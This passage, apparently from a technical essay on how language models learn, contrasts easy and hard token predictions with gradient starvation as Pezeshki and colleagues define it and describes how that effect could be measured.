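This also differs from gradient starvation as Pezeshki and colleagues defined it, which concerns features that help predict the same label. An easy token and a hard token are separate predictions, and getting a comma right does not make the next step of a proof easier to predict. Starvation in their sense would occur if an easy cue, such as a familiar phrase, predicted the hard token itself. To show that, researchers would have to vary the cue and measure how much the model relies on it, as they have done with digits and photographs.
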